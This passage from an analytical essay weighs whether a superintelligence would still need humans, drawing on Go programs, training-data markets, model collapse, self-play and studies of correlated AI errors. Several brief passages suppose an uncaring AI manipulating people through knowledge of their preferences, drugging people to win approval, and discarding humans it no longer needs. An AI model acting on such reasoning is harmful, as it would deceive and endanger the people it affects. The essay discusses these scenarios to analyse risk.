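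Both analyses support the general pattern behind the claim about doctors, but neither reports a separate result for diagnosis. A 2024 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, cited in the newer analysis, tested diagnosis directly. Doctors who could consult the chatbot GPT-4 about written cases scored 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 74 per cent for doctors with conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. One trial on written cases can't show how often this happens in hospitals, where someone also has to examine the patient.

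In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave advice and a human made the final decision. The losses therefore measure how badly people use advice from a better judge. A superintelligence that consulted people would make the decision itself and could ignore them whenever it could tell they were wrong, so these experiments don't measure how useful their advice would be to it.

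### Learning Go with and without human games

Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones, has far more possible positions than chess. The AI company DeepMind first trained its program AlphaGo on about 30 million positions from human games, until it could often predict a strong player's next move. AlphaGo then improved by playing against versions of itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one.

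AlphaGo Zero, a later DeepMind program announced in October 2017, learned without human games. It started with the rules, played at random at first, and trained on games against itself, a method called self-play. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations, guided by a neural network that suggested moves and estimated who was winning. After the game, training adjusted the network to bring its suggestions closer to the moves the search had preferred and its estimates closer to the actual result. The improved network then guided the next search.

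After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee. A larger version trained for 40 days and beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest of the earlier programs, by 89 games to 11.

DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games for comparison. The human games gave this network a head start, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day, although the network trained on human games remained better at predicting professionals' moves. During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard sequences that human players use, and later abandoned some of them for its own.

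This is the clearest case of a machine replacing recorded human knowledge. Ongoing human thought was even less useful to it than that record, at least for learning how to play. People still supplied the rules and designed the learning method.

But Go is unusually well suited to self-play. Its rules are complete and never change, a computer can tell who won each finished game, and playing another takes little compute. Most knowledge isn't like this. An AI can't discover whether a drug works by playing against itself, because nobody has written down all the rules of how the human body works. It has to test the drug, which takes time and materials and may harm someone. In politics or art, people don't agree on what counts as winning. Mathematics and programming are closer to Go, since a computer can often check the answer, though how far language models can teach themselves in these fields is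 a separate question.

### A blind spot that a machine found

Self-play also left Go programs with a serious weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an algorithm trained to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The algorithm learned to lead KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones, and then to surround the ring. KataGo did not respond until it was too late to save the stones.

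A human could copy the trick. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, used it to beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at settings where even top professionals normally lose. The same player also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server, and beat it in another game after giving it a nine-stone head start, a handicap a teacher might give a beginner.

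KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of such attacks to its training. This made the attacks harder but did not stop them. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), researchers trained a new attacker that won 65 per cent of its games against the December 2023 version. The developer then added positions from that attacker, and the researchers trained another that beat the May 2024 version. They note that the positions KataGo gets wrong are easy for a human to play correctly.

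A program can be far better than any human overall and still make mistakes that an ordinary player would avoid. A human watching KataGo could have saved it from some of these losses. This is good evidence that a mind that is much weaker on average can still be useful, and it gives a cautious AI a reason to have its play checked by someone who learned differently.

The Go attack is much weaker evidence that the checker must be human. People decided to look for a flaw and built the algorithm, but the algorithm found the attack, exploiting a flaw that professionals had missed. The later attackers were also programs. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if a superintelligence wanted different points of view, it could design a wide range of AI minds, more varied than humans and cheaper to run.

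### Grandmasters as pupils

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, taught itself chess in the same way. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero, including some that seemed to go beyond what humans knew. Four top grandmasters studied positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four became better at solving positions of this kind.

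Here the humans learned from the machine, so this gives an AI no reason to need them. An AI that wanted another player who understood AlphaZero's ideas could copy AlphaZero. It does suggest that people can learn some of what a stronger program knows, which would narrow the capability gap and might make them better at noticing the program's mistakes. But these players were among the best in the world at chess, and they needed researchers to find the lessons for them.

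## Training data: how far AI improvement still depends on human work

Programs can now master chess and Go without studying human games. But language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learned to write from human writing, and the companies that build them spend large sums on new work from experts. So people do supply something that improves AI, and condition (1) holds at least for the companies. It is less clear how much of this work has to come from living people, or whether an AI acting for itself would want it.

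### What people supply

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text. Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for its first Llama model and 15 trillion for its third, according to Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*. Much of this text comes from the web, where people wrote it for reasons other than training AI. It is recorded human knowledge, and its usefulness doesn't depend on its authors still being alive.

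After pretraining, a model can continue a text but is not yet good at following instructions. Developers therefore train it on demonstrations, in which an expert answers a request and often writes out the reasoning. They also have people rate the model's own answers, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely.

For some subjects, an expert can write a problem and its correct answer without explaining how to get there. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model then tries many approaches, and a program rewards the attempts that end in the right answer. This takes less of the expert's time than a full demonstration, but someone still has to write the problems. When no program can check the result, as with a legal brief, experts may write a marking scheme or grade the work themselves.

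### Who pays for it

Mercor, a company in San Francisco, finds experts to do this work for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to a financial document obtained by The Information and reported in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (茄子, 2026). About 91 per cent came from companies that develop large AI models. Mercor pays the experts roughly two-thirds of its revenue, which would be about $400 million in six months. Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI sell similar services, so the whole market is larger.

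Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026) reported in February that more than 30,000 people were working through Mercor, for up to $100 an hour. By October, recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), claims that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but his company's revenue supports the claim so far. Once a model improves, old training material is no longer useful to it, and developers have reason to buy harder material.

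But the buyers are companies run by people, who have to obey the law and want to sell products to other people. No AI is paying these experts for its own purposes. So although the market is good evidence that human work still improves AI, it provides almost none on condition (4), whether an AI that wanted such work would pay for it.

Experts also sell their knowledge in a form that buyers can keep. Minfin quotes Foody as saying that people will teach an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks) to do a job once, so that it can do the job a million times. Each lesson turns continuing human thought into recorded knowledge, so the teacher stays in demand only while there is something else to teach.

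Some researchers expect practice environments, which are simulated copies of workplace software, to replace human feedback in certain areas. Mercor bought Deeptune, a firm that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practise in. People still build the environments, but an agent can try a task in one many times without a person grading each attempt.

### How models forget when they learn from each other

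The obvious substitute for human writing is model-written text, which researchers call synthetic data. The best-known argument against relying on it comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They studied what happens when developers train a model on human text, then train each new model on the previous model's output.

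Errors enter in three ways. A finite sample leaves out some rare things by chance. The model may be too simple to represent the data, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two humps. The training method may also introduce biases. Each generation of models inherits the errors of the one before and adds more. In this process, called model collapse, rare cases disappear early on, and later the output becomes narrow and bears little resemblance to the original data.

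Suppose one word in every thousand is "heron". A sample of 100 words will leave it out about nine times in ten. A model that copies the word frequencies in a sample that omits it will never write "heron", and neither will its successors if each is trained only on the output of the one before.

A bell curve can collapse too, if each new curve is fitted to 100 numbers drawn from the previous one. The width of the curve depends on its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The simplest way to estimate the variance is to average the squared distances from the sample's own mean. But the sample's mean lies closer to those particular numbers than the true mean does, so the estimate is 1 per cent too small on average. The expected variance is therefore multiplied by 0.99 each generation, falling to about 37 per cent of the original after 100 generations and below 1 per cent after 500.

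Dividing by 99 corrects this bias, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still goes to zero in the long run. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows 25 simulated runs with 100 numbers per generation, and the curve narrows towards zero width in all of them. With the correction, the expected variance stays constant only because the curve becomes extremely wide for a time in a very few runs, which offsets the many runs where it narrows. The mean also drifts, because each sample's mean differs slightly from the curve's and nothing corrects the error.

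However, collapse can be very slow. Suresh and colleagues found that the number of generations before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. In their simplest model of language, a word that appears 1,000 times in the original text has at least a 63 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 generations. Training sets contain trillions of tokens, so common words would survive for a very long time if real models copied word frequencies this faithfully, but they don't.

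Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text. When each generation learned only from the previous one's output, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 20 to 28. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original data, performance declined only slightly over the generations.

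### Keeping the original data

Developers don't have to discard old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing all earlier data with each generation's output to keeping the original data and adding each generation's output to it.

They worked out the difference exactly for linear regression, the standard method of fitting a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. If new data replace old, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the tenth model has ten times the error of the first. If data accumulate, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the data. Its random errors shift the fitted line a tenth as far and, because the measure of error is squared, add a hundredth as much to the total. The total error, as a multiple of the first model's, is therefore 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ..., which is about 1.55 after ten generations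 and never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

In experiments with small language models, error likewise rose when synthetic text replaced the original text, and stayed level or fell when synthetic text was added to it. But a model that generated images of faces still got slowly worse when synthetic images were added to the originals, and it stopped producing details such as glasses.

Schaeffer and colleagues later argued that much of the dispute over model collapse was about how to define it. They found eight definitions in 28 papers, and concluded that the most alarming predictions assume that developers delete all their earlier data after each round. They still take the loss of rare cases seriously. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that languages with little written material may be affected earlier and more severely than widely used ones.

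Other researchers are less reassured. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that mixing real and synthetic data does not generally solve the problem unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises the result as showing that even 0.1 per cent of synthetic data can halt progress. This is consistent with the proof by Gerstgrasser and colleagues that error stays below a ceiling. The newer claim is that error may stop falling as developers add data, which is a serious problem for anyone trying to improve a model. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) adds that accumulating data protects well-behaved models, but that some models still collapse badly.

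Researchers have more recently studied how much real data is enough. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) shows mathematically that repeated training settles into a stable range if the ratio of human to synthetic data is above a threshold. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) gives an exact condition under which adding a stage of synthetic training works better than using the same real data alone. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) shows that larger and larger synthetic samples can prevent collapse even without new real data. In its simplest example, doubling the sample each round limits the final error to twice that of a model trained on the real data. But twenty doublings make the sample about a million times larger, so this method soon takes an enormous amount of compute.

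### Real data without new human thought

Research on model collapse suggests that models which learn from each other need another source of data to correct their errors, but it doesn't prove that AI will always need humans. Measuring more trees will correct a bell curve that describes their heights, and the original texts can do the same for a model trained on human writing. Gerstgrasser and colleagues avoided collapse by keeping the same original data set in every generation, without any new human writing.

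For the original data in their language experiments, they used TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rather than by people. The stories worked as an anchor because they stayed fixed, though the models that wrote them had learned from human writing.

A small amount of human writing can also yield a lot of useful training data. For *It's All Training* (2026), researchers had AI models turn 58,698 Wikipedia articles, along with some cookery pages and other documents, into nearly 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers. A language model trained only on this synthetic text came within 5 percentage points of Qwen3-0.6B, an open model of similar size, on multiple-choice tests, and within 1 point on open-ended ones. It also beat otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia or on educational web documents by 11 to 17 points.

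The models did poorly on tests of the broad knowledge found on the web, since a few tens of thousands of articles don't contain it. They also depended on human writing, both for the original articles and for training the AI systems that expanded them. But all of this human knowledge was already recorded, so an AI with a good archive could repeat the process without further human help.

Shumailov and colleagues call for a continuing supply of data that language models did not generate. One good reason is that archives go out of date. A model can't learn what happened in 2040 from text written in 2026. But an AI could use instruments to collect new data on earthquakes or chemical reactions, and would need living people only to learn new things about people.

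### Models that set their own problems

Training on checkable answers reduces the need for demonstrations but still uses problems that people have collected. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead built a language model that writes its own problems. They warned that human tasks "may offer limited learning potential for a superintelligent system".

The model invents a short computer program and an input, and a standard Python interpreter runs the program to find the correct output. This gives three kinds of exercise, in which the model must predict the output from the program and the input, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. The interpreter checks each answer.

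A model that invents its own exercises could earn easy rewards by making them trivial, so Zhao and colleagues made the reward for inventing an exercise depend on how often the model solved it. An exercise that it always or never solves earns nothing. Otherwise the reward is one minus the success rate, so an exercise it solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75. As the model improves, its old exercises become too easy and it has to invent harder ones.

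The researchers gave the model a single example, a program that returns whatever it receives. A version with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) then raised its average score on standard coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 curated problems, averaged 48.6 but scored higher on mathematics alone, 41.6 to 39.1.

The "zero" refers only to this last stage of training. Absolute Zero began with Qwen2.5, an already pretrained model, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from random play. The gains from Absolute Zero's method depended heavily on the quality of the starting model. It added about 13 points to a larger Qwen model but only 3 to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta.

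*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites evidence that training on checkable answers mainly strengthens lines of reasoning that the pretrained model can already produce, which may explain why AI improvement still depends on human work. Rewards can teach a model to reliably solve a problem that it first solves only once in 50 attempts, but if it never solves the problem, there is no success to reward.

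Later systems have extended the method. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), R-Zero trains one copy of a model to set problems at the edge of what another copy can solve, and Agent0 does something similar for tasks that use software tools. The survey also warns that such systems collapse unless developers control what enters the training set and tie the rewards to something real.

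Training often stalls before that. *R-Diverse* (2026) attributes this to problems that only seem varied. A system may avoid repeating itself within one batch but return to old problems in later batches, or it may change the wording while testing the same skill. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) reports that self-training systems often plateau or collapse after a few rounds. It argues that any system working from a fixed data set, or from none, will eventually run out of things to learn.

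This is an obstacle for AI that learns in isolation, but it does not show that the missing information must come from people. An AI can use a proof checker to verify a new theorem, and a laboratory to test whether a new material conducts electricity. The plateaus are also weak evidence about a superintelligence, because the largest model in the Absolute Zero experiments had 14 billion parameters, and larger models gained more from the method than smaller ones.

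### What only living people can supply

An AI that had copied everything people have recorded, and had its own laboratories and methods of checking its work, might still lack professional know-how. Foody says that no model inherently knows how a particular job gets done, or how a particular company wants it done. An AI could presumably learn the job by practising. The company's customs are harder to discover from outside, but they matter only as long as companies insist on them. Much of what lawyers know is similar, because a good legal argument is partly one that human judges will accept.

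Human preferences are the strongest candidate. Whether a town's residents would rather have a park or a car park is a fact about the residents, so it can't be settled without them, and they may change their minds next year. Their answer would be no less valuable to a far more capable AI, because people don't need to be clever to know what they like. An AI could predict preferences from old records, but it would sometimes have to check its predictions by asking people. Condition (2) therefore seems more likely to hold for preferences than for mathematics or chess.

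The difficulty is with condition (1), because an AI that did not care about humans would not want to please them for its own sake. It might still want to know their preferences while they controlled things it needed, such as money or power stations, just as a company studies its customers. But knowing what people want is as useful for manipulating them as for serving them, and the knowledge would lose most of its value once the AI no longer needed their cooperation.

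An AI that cared about humans would still want to know their preferences, since it couldn't serve them well otherwise. That concern would protect them, and their usefulness as informants would follow from it. Even so, needing the information would give the AI a good reason to ask people what they wanted instead of deciding for them, which might help keep them free as well as alive.

An AI might also come to want high ratings for their own sake, because developers reward models for answers that people rate highly. It would then have a lasting use for human judges. But it would get the most approval from people it had bred or drugged to approve of everything, and it would have no reason to let them leave.

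## Human scientists beside AI systems: does a weaker but different mind help?

People's preferences are facts about people, so an AI has to learn them from people. But in most of science, a superintelligence could examine the same cells, stars and equations as human scientists, and by definition it would understand them better. It might still ask for the scientists' opinion, because they might make different mistakes from its own.

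The diversity argument holds that an adviser who makes more mistakes than you do can still be worth hearing if their mistakes are different, because they may catch an error you would have missed. The Go program KataGo lost games in positions that humans find easy, which gives the argument some support. How much a weaker adviser can help depends mainly on the gap in ability and on how much the two sets of mistakes overlap.

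### What a worse adviser adds to an estimate

Suppose an AI estimates the melting point of a new alloy, and a human expert estimates it too. Neither tends to guess too high or too low. The AI can take a weighted average of the two estimates, with more weight on the more reliable one. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, traces the best choice of weights to Bates and Granger, who published it in 1969. With those weights, the error variance (the average squared error) of the combined estimate is

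s₁²s₂²(1 − r²) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂)

Here s₁ is the typical size of the AI's error, s₂ is the typical size of the expert's, and r is the correlation between the two errors. The errors are unrelated if r is 0 and always rise and fall together if r is 1.

These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows how a superintelligence's errors would compare with ours. If the AI's typical error is 1, the expert's is 10, and their errors are uncorrelated, the formula gives a combined error variance of 100/101, about 1 per cent lower than the AI's alone. If the expert's typical error is 100, the reduction is about 0.01 per cent. Adding a second, equally accurate AI whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 with the first's reduces the variance by 5 per cent. This near-copy therefore helps more than the independent expert, unless the expert's typical error is less than about 4.4 times the AI's.

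The AI also has to know how inaccurate the expert is. In the first example, the expert's estimate should get a weight of 1/101. Weighting the two estimates equally would make the AI's error variance 25 times larger.

More experts would help, but only up to a point, because people share misconceptions. If the experts' errors were all independent, a hundred experts of this kind would together be as accurate as the AI, and consulting them would halve the AI's error variance. If the correlation between any two experts' errors is instead 0.1, a hundred of them would reduce the variance by about 8 per cent, and eight billion equally good experts would reduce it by only 9 per cent. An AI that wanted second opinions would therefore have little reason to keep everyone.

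Overlap between the human's errors and the AI's matters even more. With a correlation of 0.1, the expert whose errors are ten times larger adds nothing. A stronger correlation makes the expert useful again. The formula then gives the expert a negative weight, so the AI should move its estimate slightly away from the expert's, because the expert's large error is evidence about the AI's small one. At a correlation of 0.5, this would reduce the variance by 18 per cent. It works only if the AI knows the correlation accurately, and forecasters have generally done better by ignoring correlations than by trying to estimate them. An AI could also use an older and worse version of itself for the same purpose.

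A gain of 1 per cent could still be worth having if the decision were important enough, but it shrinks quickly. If the AI halves its typical error and the expert doesn't improve, the expert's contribution falls to about a quarter of what it was. Condition (5), that human usefulness lasts as the AI improves, would then fail with no clear moment at which people became useless.

### Hong and Page's theorem

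Averaging makes odd ideas look less valuable than they can be. Scientists looking for a proof or a drug keep the best suggestion they receive and discard the rest, so one good suggestion can make up for many bad ones, provided that somebody can recognise it.

The best-known formal argument for diversity concerns this kind of search. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, imagine problem solvers who each improve a solution until they get stuck, then pass it on. They conclude that a random team from a large, diverse pool can beat a team of the best individual performers, because the best performers tend to think alike. By diversity they mean differences in how people represent a problem and try to solve it. The University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* explains that they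 did not necessarily mean differences of race, gender or age.

*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example. Four possible solutions, A, B, C and D, are worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1 respectively. The first solver can improve only A to B and C to D, the second only B to C, and the third only A to B. The first solver reaches an average value of 0.75 across the four starting points, and the other two each average about 0.69.

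Ten copies of the first solver still average 0.75, because they all get stuck at B. But the first and second solvers together reach D from any starting solution, because the weaker second solver supplies the one step that the first lacks. The third solver is as weak as the second, but it adds nothing to the first, which can already get from A to B.

Hong and Page assume that no solver always finds the best solution alone, that every solution short of the best can be improved by at least one solver, and that one solver is better on average than any other. They also assume that several copies of a solver do no better than one. Under these assumptions, a large enough random group will beat an equally large group of the best performers from a big enough pool.

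In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem's assumptions nearly amount to its conclusion. She points out that they guarantee success for all the solvers working together and occasional failure for the best one working alone, so it is no surprise that the full set beats copies of the best. If there are six solvers, the theorem might compare two groups of fifty. Fifty random picks from the six will almost certainly include all of them, while the best fifty out of 10,000 random picks will almost certainly be copies of the same solver. No employer chooses between groups like these. Thompson also found a counterexample to the theorem as first published. Adding the assumption that no two solutions have the same value rules it out.

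Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which ten search procedures picked at random from 6,840 beat the ten best. Abigail Thompson reproduced the result. But when she picked ten procedures that differed from each other as much as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than a typical random ten. She attributes the random team's success to randomness, which computer scientists have used for decades to improve search. If she is right, an AI could get much of the same benefit from a random number generator.

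Other researchers disagree about how much of the idea holds up. Romaniega proves that ability beats diversity under assumptions he considers more realistic. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates the original models and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models can't reliably show when. According to *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, random groups tend to be more varied than groups of experts when a problem has many misleading near-solutions and many possible approaches. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research in which diversity mattered more for estimating quantities, while ability tended to matter more for hard technical and mathematical problems.

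To apply the theorem to humans and a superintelligence, we would have to assume that some human could take the next step whenever the superintelligence gets stuck, which is the point in doubt. The rule about copies is also wrong for a capable AI, which could tell each copy to try a different method.

### Seventy-three scholars and 25 language models

*Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 senior researchers and 60 doctoral students with 25 language models on the same tasks. The team had collected a large set of academic papers and recorded whether each one's title and abstract discussed racial or gender inequality. Participants predicted which features of a paper, such as the estimated share of women among its authors, were associated with each topic, and whether the association was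 positive or negative. In the harder tasks, they chose from 78 possible pairs of features.

Li and colleagues used machine learning to find the strongest patterns in the papers and scored each prediction against them. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than random guessing, and −1 means the prediction was completely backwards. They then pooled all the humans' predictions and, separately, all the models' predictions.

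| Task | Average human | Average AI | Humans pooled | AIs pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.475 |
| Gender, single features | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.693 |
| Race, pairs of features | 0.128 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.528 |
| Gender, pairs of features | −0.005 | −0.013 | −0.009 | −0.017 |

The average AI matched the average human on the first task, did slightly better on the second and did much better on the third. Neither group did better than chance on the fourth. Pooling helped the humans more. On the first task, it raised their score by 0.173 and the models' score by only 0.059, which gave the human crowd a clear lead. The humans kept their lead on both single-feature tasks when Li and colleagues compared crowds of equal size, so having more people doesn't explain it.

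The human predictions were on average 86 per cent more varied, and more varied crowds gained more from pooling, as the diversity argument predicts. But the human crowd's lead was statistically significant only on the first task (P = 0.023). If the four tests were independent and there were no real difference, there would still be about a 9 per cent chance of at least one result that strong. The evidence that the human predictions were more varied is much stronger than the evidence that this variety made them better.

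The third task is the most relevant to a superintelligence because it had the largest gap in ability between individual humans and individual AIs. Pooling raised the humans' score more than the AIs', but the AI crowd still scored higher. That lead could also be luck. The human crowd led only where the average human was already close to the average AI.

The participants also wrote theories to explain their predictions, and revised them after seeing the results. Independent raters who didn't know who had written each theory preferred the AIs' theories. These were longer and more complicated, but more complicated theories were not associated with better predictions. The models revised their theories more than the humans did. Humans made bigger changes when their predictions had been worse, while the size of the models' changes had little to do with how wrong they had been. An AI might learn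 something from the way humans revise their theories, though it could presumably adopt the same habit without keeping humans around.

Humans and models also shared some blind spots. The estimated share of women among a paper's authors was one of the best predictors of whether it discussed race, but only 18 of the 98 participants chose it. Only six noticed that the share of Asian authors helped to predict whether a paper discussed gender. Most people and models apparently expected authors' race to predict discussion of race and their gender to predict discussion of gender, and adding more opinions doesn't help much when nearly everyone makes the same mistake.

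Li and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their benchmark. It measures correlations in one set of papers, so it can't show which theory identifies the right causes, and a theory that scores badly might still be valuable. The tasks used a fixed list of features and a fixed format, which may have suited the models, and the project is a single case study. Most importantly for the diversity argument, it compared only a human crowd with an AI crowd. The researchers suggest that several scientists working with one strong AI might beat either crowd, but they leave this for others to test.

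### Models that make the same mistakes

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, also found that language models give similar answers. They gave more than 70 models open-ended requests from real users. Each model answered each of 100 requests 50 times, and the researchers measured how similar the answers were, on a scale where answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79 per cent of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river. Two models from the same family produced an identical motto for a social media page about wealth and success.

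*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these numbers exaggerate the problem. Two answers to the same request share a subject and a format, so they will seem similar even if their ideas differ. For example, a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief can have a similarity score of about 0.7. Some sameness remains even after correcting for this, since the original pairs of answers scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

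The larger gap in the evidence is that Jiang and colleagues didn't ask any humans. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a human crowd might have done the same. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers in a small pilot but didn't use them because they suspected that most came from language models. Li and colleagues do include a human comparison, but on a very different task. The difference they found appeared in the numerical predictions as well as in the wording of the theories, so it wasn't only stylistic.

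Shared errors matter more to the diversity argument than shared metaphors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voted on each question of a law test. The majority was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions and the best single model on 90.5 per cent, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent. The vote fell short because models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

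*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers far more models. On one collection of tests, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, at least about double the researchers' baselines. The rate was higher for more accurate models. This is probably the most encouraging finding here for people who hope human variety will stay useful, because if the trend continued, better AIs would be worse at checking each other. But better models also make fewer errors, so there would be less to check.

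In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models from different companies to forecast the probability of 568 events whose outcomes he already knew. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that he cites for human forecasters. Part of this correlation comes from how he measured it, because two forecasters who answer "50 per cent" to everything will make identical errors, whatever their reasons. The human crowd was also much more accurate than any of the models, so this is not a case of weaker minds helping a stronger one.

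Spiro also found signs that the models had inherited their biases from people. Before ChatGPT, human forecasters already leaned the wrong way on roughly the same kinds of question as the models do. He compared only five categories of question, so the evidence is thin. But together with the blind spots that Li and colleagues found, it suggests that human and AI errors are correlated today, and that the illustration with uncorrelated errors overstated how much humans would help. An AI that learned less from human writing might share fewer of our mistakes, and would then have more reason to consult us.

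### Could an AI build its own dissenters?

Yudkowsky and Soares say on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence could design its own varied advisers. If they are right, the diversity argument fails condition (2).

Nobody has shown that this works for general reasoning. The easiest method is to ask an existing model to think differently, and the results so far are modest. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five ways of rewording a request for a metaphor. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling images, and another told it to work out what most models would write and then do something else. The wording of the answers became more varied by every measure. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the answers that could be classified. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from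 3.3 to about 4, and that rise might be due to chance.

Different training is more promising. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, played differently from people. Today's language models, by contrast, learned from much the same internet text, and developers then trained them to please people with similar tastes. Spiro lists both as possible reasons for the correlation, along with similarities in design, but couldn't tell how much each contributed. Developers chose all of these, and an AI that wanted variety could choose differently, for example by giving each new mind different data or having some learn from experiments and others from simulations.

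The AI would need minds that were both competent and different, since a program that answers at random is very different from an expert but no use to one. Accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, which is some evidence that this combination is hard to achieve. It would be just as hard for human advisers, who would also have to be competent enough to matter. The reply fails only if humans have a useful way of thinking that an AI far more capable than us could neither build nor imitate. I know of no evidence that we do, but present-day AI is a poor guide to what a superintelligence could build.

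If the AI relied on human variety, it would have a reason to leave at least some people free to live and study without its help. Li and colleagues found that the humans' theories became about 12 per cent less varied once everybody had seen the same results. People who took all their ideas from the AI would presumably lose much more variety, and would then be no use as independent advisers.

### AI systems doing AI research

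Humans still contribute a good deal to AI research itself. This field matters most for condition (5), because an AI that could improve itself without human help could widen the capability gap.

Machines began doing whole cycles of research some time ago. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot King and his colleagues built to study yeast genes. Adam chose experiments that would separate competing hypotheses, ran them with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis based on the results. King calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way. He thinks human scientists are still better at handling the physical world, at the unwritten skills of experimenting, and at recognising which questions are important and not just answerable.

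In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise that work. Anthropic was assessing its own product and, as it acknowledges, used its own models to make the ratings. Even so, the rise over six months is too large to dismiss.

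The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that humans had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

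Independent tests have had mixed results. Chen Yueh-Han and co-authors found that methods devised by AI beat ideas from 28 human researchers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written those papers rejected both of the resulting studies. Two cases are too few to estimate how often such work would be rejected, and people who have already answered a question may be hard to satisfy. But the result fits King's view that carrying out research is easier to automate than judging it.

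### Skill and goals

Some of this human contribution would be of no use to an AI with goals of its own. OpenAI says that "people still set our research priorities". They do so partly because they may be better at guessing which projects will succeed, and partly because it is their company and they decide what it is for. An AI that lacked the skill of guessing which projects will succeed would have a reason to ask for help. But an AI that had already settled on its own aims would gain nothing from having somebody else choose them, even if that person chose wisely.

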